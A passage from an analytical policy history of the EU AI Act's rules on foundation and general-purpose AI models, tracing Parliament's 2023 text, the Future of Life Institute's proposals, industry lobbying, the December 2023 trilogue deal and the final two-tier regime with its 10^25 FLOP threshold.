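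The small firm selling a CV-ranking tool built on GPT-3 would have been better off under Parliament's text than under any earlier official draft. The firm would keep its own duties as a provider, but Article 28 also required the developer of a foundation model built directly into such a product to supply documentation, relevant information and technical access or other assistance. OpenAI could protect its trade secrets but could not simply refuse to help. A new Article 28a made unfair contract terms imposed on small firms non-binding, including terms that excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence. Parliament was proposing to give such firms by law some of the rights that Lilian Edwards had thought they were unlikely to win by contract.

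EDRi still found the text too narrow. Chander told Corporate Europe Observatory that it covered foundation models only "to a limited extent" and was much narrower than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. She was right that the new duties covered fewer systems. The April draft's recitals expressly excluded "simple multi-purpose AI systems" that could not be adapted to a wide range of tasks. A system that only transcribed and translated speech might fall outside Article 28b, even though many companies could build on it and inherit its errors.

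The requirements were also lighter than those for high-risk systems, with no general duty to keep logs or design for human oversight. It was sensible to leave human oversight to the customer, but the exclusion of smaller general-purpose systems is harder to defend, since their customers can't see the training data either.

Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* criticised the article from the other direction. The Brussels economic think tank saw no need to apply every obligation in full to both small and large developers, and feared that doing so would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also thought the duties lacked detail. The technical standards needed to define an "appropriate" level of predictability had not been written, so much of the practical burden remained undecided.

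### Stanford's test of existing models

The day after Parliament's vote, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which assessed how far existing models met the new requirements. They found 22 requirements for foundation models in the text and tested models against the 12 that they could judge from public information. Three of the 12 concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

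They examined the main models of ten developers and scored each requirement from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored every developer separately and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The whole team then settled the differences. Tech Brew (2023) and Techzine's *Research* reported these scores:

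| Model | Developer | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience, with Hugging Face | 36 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Under 10 |
| Jurassic-2 | AI21 Labs | Under 10 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Under 10 |

Most developers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and testing. Many listed their models' risks, but few described what they had done about them, and none explained why they could not remove the risks that remained. OpenAI had said in its report on GPT-4 that it would not disclose the model's size, training data or computing resources, citing competition and safety.

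Open models scored well on disclosure. GPT-NeoX's developer, for example, received 19 of 20 points for data and computing resources. Closed models did better on deployment, because a company that runs its own model can control access to it. Google received 11 of 12 points in that category for PaLM 2. BLOOM's high score therefore reflected good documentation by its developers, and a customer could learn little from it about whether the model was safe.

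No developer was breaking the law, since Article 28b was only Parliament's negotiating position. Bommasani and colleagues devised the scoring criteria themselves, because the article did not say how much disclosure was enough. They acknowledged that the ten requirements they left out included some of the most substantive, so their scores understated how hard full compliance would be.

They nevertheless concluded that compliance with the 12 requirements was feasible. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42. This doesn't prove that a single company could reach 42, because some of BigScience's points came from openness and some of OpenAI's came from control over its model. But a company can describe its training data and energy use without releasing the model, so OpenAI could have earned most of the points GPT-4 missed. That is fairly strong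 evidence against Microsoft's claim in autumn 2022 that a developer who did not know a tool's purpose could not comply with any of the requirements.

The researchers "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the months that followed, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024). They had already recommended that Parliament and the Council consider imposing some additional duties, such as reporting how people used a model, only on the most influential developers.

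## The trilogue fight over foundation models, July to December 2023

Trilogues on the AI Act began as soon as Parliament had voted in June 2023. The two sides were far apart on general-purpose AI. The Council of the European Union wanted the Commission to write the developers' duties later, in an implementing act, while Parliament had listed duties for foundation models in Article 28b. The negotiators started with easier subjects and, according to a Council note, settled some of the less controversial parts of the bill on 18 July. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told them what it wanted in the final text.

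### FLI's July paper

Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, preferred Parliament's duties but the Council's scope. They wanted Article 28b to apply to a single category, general-purpose AI systems, which would include foundation models and the more versatile generative systems. Their definition covered any system, open-source or not, that people could use in and adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks, including some it was not designed for.

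Brakel and Uuk's main argument was that placing extra duties only on foundation models would give developers an incentive to avoid making them. They took a foundation model to be one that other companies build on, so a developer could escape the duties by selling its chatbot directly to the public and barring European firms from building on it, at least for a while. The law would then favour one business model over another, and small firms would lose access to the best systems. They gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of a general-purpose system that was not a foundation model, because they believed it was available only as a stand-alone product.

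This was a doubtful reading of Parliament's text, which defined a foundation model by how a developer had trained and designed it. Article 28b applied whether the developer offered the model alone or inside a product. Anthropic had also been offering Claude to other companies since March. Brakel and Uuk had a better objection to the definition's phrase "broad data at scale". A developer might train a very general system mostly in simulated environments, with much less data, and that system could fall outside the law. They were thinking about systems that plan and act as well as write, and mentioned chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

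FLI also proposed a new Article 28b(5) on "know your customer" checks, which banks use to identify their clients. Parliament's negotiators had dropped a similar rule that spring. Under FLI's version, a developer would ask its business customers how they intended to use and modify the model, then check regularly that they were doing what they had declared. If a check revealed a risk, the developer would ask the customer to change its use of the model, or would restrict or withdraw access.

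The small firm with the CV-ranking tool would therefore have had to tell OpenAI that it was ranking job applicants. Google and Microsoft had argued in 2022 that developers could not know what customers used their models for, and requiring developers to ask was a good answer to that. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had itself proposed such checks for sensitive areas and that OpenAI favoured them. They also wanted to stop developers from using the checks to gain a competitive advantage over their customers. That would be hard to enforce, since a developer that knows what hundreds of firms are building has a good idea of which products to build next. The checks would also do little for open-source models, because a developer can't withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded.

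FLI still wanted a notified body to inspect developers' documents and procedures, as it had in March 2022. Brakel and Uuk also called for independent auditors to test the systems for dangerous capabilities, unethical behaviour and possible use as weapons, and to certify them before release. Their proposed legal wording did not mention these tests. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits before launch.

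FLI asked the negotiators to delete the Council's Article 4c, which exempted developers who excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), which came out of a workshop of academics and campaigners in Amsterdam, calls the exemption "a dangerous loophole" and recommends independent audits.

FLI had raised concerns about harm to society in its first position paper. It now asked for the words "society as a whole" to be added to the definition of significant risk and to the rules on high-risk systems in Article 6. Brakel and Uuk gave the example of Cambridge Analytica's micro-targeting of voters in the Brexit referendum. This was a poor example, because the British data protection regulator had concluded in 2020 that the company took no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. The change to Article 6 also would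 not have covered political advertising, because FLI put the new words in a sentence that dealt only with critical infrastructure.

To enforce all this, FLI wanted an independent EU agency, the AI Office. Developers would inform the office of their release plans for systems still in development, and civil society groups would join its talks with developers. Researchers vetted by the office would get access to advanced models. FLI took this idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which gives researchers access to platforms' data.

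Brakel and Uuk expected governments to object that this would hold back European AI. They replied that computing power, data and talent would decide Europe's position, and that OpenAI alone had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. They also compared AI with commercial aviation. Between 1998 and 2008, under heavy regulation, the risk of dying on a flight fell by 83 per cent while the distance passengers flew grew by 5 per cent a year. FLI thought strict rules could start a similar "race to the top" in AI and give European developers a reputation for trustworthy products.

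The aviation figures show that an industry can grow quickly under strict safety rules, but not that the rules caused the growth, which cheaper fares may explain just as well. Airlines also have a commercial reason to be safe that AI developers may lack, because plane crashes are widely reported, while a job applicant may never find out that a model lowered her score.

### A top tier for "very capable" models

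Negotiators met in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October but failed to agree on which uses of AI were high-risk. The Commission also made an oral suggestion on foundation models. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) cites a press report that, under the suggestion, all foundation models would follow basic practices such as documentation and testing, while a second tier might also face evaluation or third-party audits.

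By the middle of the month the negotiators were considering a more detailed version. Every developer of a foundation model would disclose information about its architecture, training and benchmark results, and would let copyright holders opt out. A top tier of "very capable foundation models" would cover those that exceeded the state of the art and whose abilities "may not yet be fully understood", as Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the plan. Independent auditors would vet these models regularly. A separate category would cover general-purpose systems "at scale", meaning those with very many users. Gulf News compared the approach with the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms.

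The Future Society, the think tank that had signed FLI's open letter in October 2022, had published a similar scheme on 27 September. Its *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposes three tiers. The lowest covers generative AI systems, which have more than 400 providers, and the upper two cover general-purpose models. The think tank counted about 14 providers in the middle tier and about ten in the top one; six companies appeared in both. Only the top tier would have to meet every requirement.

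The Future Society wanted to sort models into tiers by the generality of their capabilities, which it thought predicted their risks quite well. Because generality is hard to measure, it proposed using the amount of computation used to train a model as a stand-in until someone found a better measure. Developers can estimate this amount before training starts, since it is one of their largest costs. The October plan included a similar idea. Hogan Lovells (2023) reported that computing power or the amount of training data would determine which models were "very capable".

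The Future Society published its scheme less than a week before the Commission spoke in Strasbourg, so it may have influenced the Commission. But Open Future, a digital policy think tank, had suggested something similar in July, and in June the Stanford researchers who tested models against Article 28b had recommended extra duties for the most influential developers. The Commission could have got the idea from any of them.

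FLI had not asked for tiers, and in July it had supported the Council's single category, partly because it feared that separate classes would give developers a reason to shut out small firms. Tiers based on capability did not create that incentive, because a developer could not leave the top tier by refusing to serve a recruitment firm.

### What the companies asked for

Google, Microsoft and Meta sent detailed papers to the member states during the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained them from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests and described them in its November report. In September Microsoft welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", but wanted to exempt models that were not on the market and remove the references to independent experts. All three opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta thought the Act was "not the right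 place to regulate copyright".

On 13 October Microsoft sent out an updated paper recommending that the Act deal with foundation models by "focusing only on the most capable category of models". The Observatory regards this as proof of inside knowledge, because the press reported the tiered approach only on 17 October. But Open Future had written publicly about the Commission's two-tier suggestion on 3 October, so Microsoft could have learned of it from public sources. Microsoft still adapted quickly, since a year earlier it had seen no need for any section on general-purpose AI. Its new proposal would limit the rules to a top tier and exempt most models.

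Google took a different position. Its *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) rejects the tier for general-purpose systems "at scale", whereas the Observatory reports that Google called for the tier for advanced models "to be rejected". For the most advanced models, Google proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts. If the law had to include an extra tier, Google wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to settle the details.

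Google also opposed using computation as a threshold. It argued that a threshold would treat two models developed with the same amount of computation alike, even if one developer checked its data for bias and kept testing the model for safety while the other did neither. Google added that new training methods could produce the same performance with less computation, and that small models such as Mistral 7B were already surprisingly good. It also rejected the number of users as a threshold, because a model with few users could do great harm if those users made decisions in critical sectors. Google preferred testing how models behaved, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how the manufacturer made them.

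Google was right that computation doesn't measure safety, but a threshold can still be a sensible way to decide which models need testing. The careful developer in Google's example should pass the tests more easily than the careless one. The crash-test comparison also weakens the case for Google's other requests. Car makers in the EU must satisfy an approval authority before selling a new model, but Google described external testing before and after marketing as part of "an unworkable framework". Google also admitted that the performance tests it preferred were not yet commonly established.

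Meta sent governments a 134-page table laid out like the document the negotiators used. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Meta used the fourth, where the negotiators would have entered their agreed wording, for its own suggestions, with reasons, on dozens of articles and sub-articles. Such a table is useful to an official with little time, and few campaign groups could afford to produce one.

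The Observatory also counted who had met EU politicians and senior officials about AI in 2023.

| | Members of Parliament | Senior Commission officials |
|---|---|---|
| All declared meetings on AI | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 185 | 84 |
| Share with companies and trade associations | 67% | 87% |

Industry had 56 per cent of the meetings with members of Parliament between 2019 and 2022, and its share had since risen. Civil society groups had only one in ten. They had 12 meetings in total at the Commission, while Google alone had ten with commissioners and their advisers.

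These figures are good evidence of unequal access but poor evidence about the trilogues. Members of Parliament held 225 of their 277 meetings before the June vote, which produced the rules on foundation models that the companies then tried to weaken. The data on members' meetings also end on 12 October, and the decisive opposition came in November from national governments, whose meetings the Observatory did not count.

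### The November revolt

Spain, which held the Council presidency, kept pursuing the tiered approach. Under its November draft, the Commission could demand access to a foundation model when investigating its developer. "High-impact" models would face adversarial testing, in which a "red team" tries to make the model misbehave, as an attacker would. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models*, the team could be internal or made up of qualified outsiders.

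France and Germany would not accept this. At a meeting on 10 November they asked for the proposed rules on foundation models to be removed, and Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. France was leading the effort to remove duties for developers, although it had written the first serious ones as Council president in May 2022.

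On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). The word "mandatory" is misleading, because the commitments would bind only the developers that signed up to them, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). A European authority would eventually monitor compliance. There would be no sanctions at first. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reports that governments would introduce them only after systematic breaches of the codes and an impact assessment.

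The three governments returned to the approach of the Commission's 2021 draft. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, wanted to "regulate the applications and not the technology". The recruitment firm would have been fully responsible for its CV-ranking tool, while relying on whatever information OpenAI chose to publish under a code of conduct.

The governments also wanted any code to apply to both small and large developers, since customers might otherwise trust the small ones less. This was sensible, but odd for governments that were trying to protect small developers from heavy rules.

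The developers were Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Mistral, a French company launched in May 2023, raised 105 million euros within four weeks and had about 18 employees. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022 and an ally of President Emmanuel Macron, ran its lobbying. He wrote that the rules on foundation models amounted to a ban on European language models. He, the chairman of Airbus and a founding partner of a venture capital fund had also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that warned of "disproportionate compliance costs". According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer.

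Aleph Alpha had a similar position in Germany. It had recently raised $500 million, and its backers included SAP and Bosch. In October, officials from the three governments met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

Corporate Europe Observatory blamed the largest American companies. Its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, published on the day of the last trilogue, called the governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". Its own November report supports a more modest conclusion. American companies had wanted the same outcome for two years, and Mistral had American investors, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. But France and Germany each had a national company to protect, which is enough to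 explain what they did. The policy might not have helped European business as a whole. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute expected Europe to end up with "European applications built on top of American foundation models", and the companies making those applications would have borne the duties that the models' developers escaped.

GZERO Media reported that the three countries could form a blocking minority in the Council. They needed a fourth, though, because a blocking minority requires at least four member states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The three had about 47 per cent between them, so any other member state would have been enough.

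Parliament reacted angrily. One of its officials told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Voss wrote that Parliament could not accept it, and that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for others, which Parliament was already asking for. There was also little time left to compromise. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) pointed out that the June 2024 elections would bring a new Parliament and Commission.

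### FLI's campaign to save the rules

FLI published *Miles Apart* (2023), a comparison of the competing proposals, three days after the joint paper appeared. The comparison found that the three governments' plan had the fewest provisions on foundation models and general-purpose AI, fewer even than President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The plan also fell short of the position the Council had adopted a year earlier. This was an effective argument to use on governments, since France, Germany and Italy had all approved that position.

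FLI made its case at greater length in *Protect the EU AI Act*. The governments had said the law should regulate products rather than technology. FLI replied that a model is a product, because OpenAI charges other companies for access to its models. On codes of conduct, FLI pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and that the Commission could not stop it. The governments also wanted developers to publish model cards, short descriptions of a model and its limits. FLI noted that Google researchers had introduced these in 2019 and that many developers already used them. Model cards also depend on the developer's own assessment, with no outside check.

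The strongest of these points is the example of X, which shows what can happen to a voluntary code when a company changes its mind. FLI overstated its case elsewhere by claiming that the three governments would exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely". Their plan was weak, but it included a supervisory authority and the possibility of later sanctions.

FLI ran the campaign under the hashtag #SaveTheEUAIAct and promoted it in its newsletter *Save the EU AI Act*, which had more than 41,000 subscribers. Risto Uuk and Jaan Tallinn published an article arguing that leaving foundation models unregulated would hurt start-ups. FLI also cited polling by YouGov and Control AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and said that over 80 per cent of the Europeans polled opposed the three governments' position. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, argued with Cédric O on X, writing that former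 officeholders should not engage in politics related to their old portfolio.

Many others also wanted binding requirements that month. Stanford CRFM (2023) lists the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Open Future and Europe's creative industries among them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance supported such requirements too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) urged the three governments not to undermine the Act. On 26 November, AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), an open letter, addressed Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz.

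FLI was therefore part of a large and rather mixed alliance. The AI Now Institute had little sympathy for FLI's concern with extreme risks, and musicians and publishers mostly wanted to know whether developers had used their work.

### The December deal

On 19 November, a day after the joint paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" but kept the two tiers. Developers of powerful models would have to document them and accept official monitoring, and codes of practice would apply to models with systemic risks. Meyer called this "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted. But it gave the three governments the codes they wanted while keeping some duties in the law. Agence Europe reported that by 27 November Parliament's negotiators were open to a code of conduct.

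On 1 December Stanford CRFM, which had run the June test of existing models, published its own compromise proposal. All developers would disclose basic facts about their models, and developers of the models with the greatest impact on society would also face outside audits and other duties. The researchers estimated what each disclosure would cost a developer, excluding lawyers' fees. They rated most of the costs "minimal" and only three, for disclosing data sources, data summaries and risks, as "some cost". The estimates were informal, but they put the burden on companies such as Mistral to say which requirement was too expensive.

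The Stanford researchers wanted to define the upper tier by impact instead of computation. They suggested counting a model's paying customers, the applications built on it, or the sensitive areas in which those applications operated. These measures are closer to what the law was meant to protect, but they are harder to apply. A developer knows its paying customers but often not their customers, and the researchers admitted that too little information was available to set a threshold.

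The last trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators spent about 36 hours on 21 unresolved issues, according to Social Europe's *The AI Act*. They reached provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December. According to a document seen by Reuters and cited by the IAPP, the Commission would keep a list of models posing "systemic risk", and developers of general-purpose AI would publish detailed summaries of their training content. The rules on police use of AI took longer, and negotiators announced a deal on the whole Act late on Friday, 8 December.

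| Text | Duties for developers generally | Extra duties for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June | The full list in Article 28b | None |
| Spanish presidency, November | Transparency | Adversarial testing |
| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | Codes of conduct and model cards | None |
| Commission, 19 November | Documentation | Monitoring and codes of practice |
| Deal, 8 December | Documentation and summaries of training content | Testing and reduction of systemic risks |

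Parliament gave up the most. Its Article 28b would have required the developer of any foundation model to identify and reduce the model's risks, but the deal required this only of developers in the upper tier. Parliament also accepted that codes of practice would work out much of the detail. In return, it got duties written into the law itself. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of legal duties, and settled for codes that would help developers meet those duties. The Council also dropped its plan to leave the developers' requirements to an implementing act. Google, Microsoft and Meta had opposed disclosing copyrighted training material and lost, although the deal required only a summary, which is much less than a full list.

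The negotiators also chose computation as the test for the upper tier. The law would presume that a model posed systemic risk if training it had taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. The Future Society had proposed computation as a stand-in in September, and the October plan had included it as a possible criterion. Biden's executive order had required developers to report to the American government above a threshold of 10^26. It is less clear why the Europeans chose a figure ten times lower.

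OpenAI had used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. GPT-3, FLI's main example since 2021, would therefore have been in the lower tier, even though its bias against Muslims could spread to every product built on it. The threshold suited FLI's concern with extreme risks from the most advanced systems better than it suited the argument FLI had usually made in Brussels. *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of legal scholars who thought the threshold would let regulators investigate the largest models immediately, but still found the systemic risk category "vague and complex".

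Fortune (2023) reported that technology lobbyists and rights groups both complained about the deal. Member states still had to approve it, and there was talk of reopening the negotiations. According to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, the governments' ambassadors considered this before approving the text, and Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024.

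## The final law compared with what FLI asked for

The member states' governments adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, two months after Parliament approved it. Its rules on general-purpose AI are in a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56. Gstrein and colleagues find this unsurprising because general-purpose AI fits none of the Act's risk categories. The chapter covers nearly all the developers that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted to cover, but it requires much less of most of them than FLI had asked for.

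### What counts as a general-purpose AI model

Article 3 of the text the Council of the EU adopted defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping, until the company puts them on the market.

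The definition includes no measure of generality. It would clearly cover GPT-3 and exclude AlphaStar, the program on FLI's 2022 list that plays a single video game. It is less clear whether the definition covers a model that only transcribes and translates speech.

Two phrases in the definition address objections that Brakel and Uuk had raised in FLI's paper of July 2023. The definition mentions large amounts of data only as a typical case, so it can cover a system that learned mostly in simulations. It also applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so a developer can't avoid the rules by selling only a finished chatbot. FLI had proposed almost the same words, "irrespective of how it is placed on the market", but Parliament's Article 28b contained a similar rule, so the phrase may not have come from FLI.

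The distinction between models and systems also removed a problem FLI had struggled with in its 2022 draft articles: how to keep the developer responsible once a customer adapted its product. Under the final Act, OpenAI remains the provider of the model, and the small recruitment firm is the provider only of the CV-ranking tool built on it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model, so the firm can usually fine-tune OpenAI's model without becoming the provider of a new one.

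### What every developer owes

Article 53 gives the providers of all general-purpose models four duties:

- Write technical documentation on the model, including how the company trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The developer may still protect its trade secrets.
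- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their work used.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office.

A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU under Article 54, who keeps the documentation for ten years.

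These are mostly documentation duties, and none of them requires a developer to make its model safer, more accurate or less biased. Annex XI, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, includes the methods the developer used to detect bias in its data, but only "where applicable". A developer that never checked for bias would have little to report and would not be required to start checking.

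Article 50 separately requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Gstrein and colleagues expect malicious users to get around this, for example by altering open-source models, but think it useful that doing so would now break the law as well as ethical norms.

### The upper tier

The Act places heavier duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model enters this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

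The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, the figure agreed in December 2023. A model below that threshold still belongs in the upper tier if it performs as well as the best models. This partly addresses Google's 2023 complaint that new training methods could produce the same performance with less computation.

The Commission bases its own decisions on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the size of the model, the amount of computation and the number of users. Gstrein and colleagues count seven criteria and read them as aimed at very big and influential companies. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

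The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without a new law, by delegated act. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. This is a much more cautious way to keep up with AI than FLI's 2021 idea of letting the AI Board rewrite the Act. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 51* still showed 10^25 in July 2026.

Developers in the upper tier have the four duties of Article 53 and four more under Article 55. They must:

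- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

### Two models on either side of the line

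Developers usually estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, then by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed to make a prediction, and about four are needed to work out how to adjust the parameter.

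Suppose one company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and another trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

- Larger model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP
- Smaller model: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The first model is at 2.4 times the threshold and the second is at 63 per cent of it. As a check, the same method gives 3.15 × 10^23 floating-point operations for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. This is in line with the usual figure.

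The developer of the larger model can calculate this before training begins. Article 52 gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will, so the notification may be due while the model is still in training. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument must rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer could therefore point to poor results on demanding tests, but probably not to strict terms of service. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier.

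The presumption does not apply to the smaller model, but the law counts cumulative computation. If the company later trained the same model on another nine trillion tokens, the total would reach 1.008 × 10^25 floating-point operations and the presumption would apply.

Many models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only the parameters used. If the larger model used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters at a time, the estimate would fall to 4.8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Two models of the same advertised size can therefore fall into different tiers.

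The next table shows what each developer must do if it keeps its model closed and if it releases the model openly. It assumes that both companies are based outside the EU, the larger model's developer does not overturn the presumption, and the smaller model stays out of the upper tier.

| Duty | Larger, closed | Larger, open | Smaller, closed | Smaller, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
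| Information for downstream companies (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU (Article 54) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notification of the Commission (Article 52) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

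Open release exempts only the smaller developer, and only from three duties. For the exemption to apply, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the model's parameters, along with information on its architecture and use.

Gstrein and colleagues attribute the exemption to an assumption that open developers already make this information available. They point out that popular open-source software comes with extensive documentation. This argument is weaker for AI models, because nobody can tell from a file of 70 billion parameters what was in the training data. A recruitment firm that picked the smaller open model would get only the public summary, and would have no right under Article 53 to the information that a closed developer must give its customers.

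Article 25 may give the firm some help. It requires companies that supply components for a high-risk system to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance they will provide. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. But a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know that the firm exists.

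The developer of the larger open model must meet every obligation in Article 55, but cybersecurity can do little to protect a model that anyone can already download. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but for an open model this would remove only the official download, and copies would remain on other people's computers. Testing and risk reduction before release therefore matter more for an open model than for a closed one.

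### Codes of practice, supervision and fines

Phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity" leave much open. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Developers are invited to take part, and campaign groups, academics and downstream companies can support the work. Until official technical standards exist, a developer can follow a code to show that it complies. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. This is the main difference from the French, German and Italian plan of November 2023, under which a company that stayed out of the code would have had no obligations.

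Brakel and Uuk had urged the negotiators to put the rules in the law itself, because leaving them to implementing acts would delay them. The final law largely does this. The Council's earlier plan to use implementing acts remains only as a fallback in Article 56, which lets the Commission set common rules that way if a code of practice is late or inadequate.

Only the Commission can enforce the chapter, and it acts through the AI Office. Its powers come in steps:

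- Article 91 lets it demand documents and further information from a developer.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or in order to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
- Article 93 lets it ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

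The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it suspects that a model belongs in the upper tier or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The second ground applies to any general-purpose model, including those below the threshold.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of 10 billion euros would face a fine of at most 300 million. The flat amount is much harsher on small companies. For most other breaches of the Act, the lower of the two limits applies to small firms, but the text adopted in 2024 did not extend this to developers of general-purpose models. A laboratory with sales of 20 million euros could in theory be fined 15 million, three quarters of its sales. The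 Commission must set proportionate fines, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them.

### FLI's requests and their outcomes

FLI made the requests below between August 2021 and July 2023. "Partly adopted" means the Act contains a recognisable version of the request but limits it to some models or changes who carries it out.

| FLI's request | Outcome | Article | What the Act provides |
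|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by default | Adopted | 3, 53 | Duties for general-purpose models whatever their use |
| Duties on the original developer | Partly adopted | 53, 55 | Mainly documentation; safety duties only in the upper tier |
| Assessment of foreseeable misuse | Partly adopted | 55 | Assessment of systemic risks, in the upper tier |
| Registration in a public database | Partly adopted | 52 | A published list of upper-tier models |
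| Assessment by a notified body | Rejected | 55, 92 | Testing by the developer; possible evaluation by the AI Office |
| Customer checks | Rejected | None | No equivalent |
| A single class of general-purpose AI | Partly adopted | 3, 51 | One definition, two sets of duties |
| Removal of the instructions-for-use exemption | Partly adopted | 25, 53 | No such exemption for models; a narrower one for systems |
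| Harm to society as a whole | Partly adopted | 3, 55 | Part of the definition of systemic risk |
| A central, independent AI body | Partly adopted | 3, 88 | An AI Office inside the Commission |
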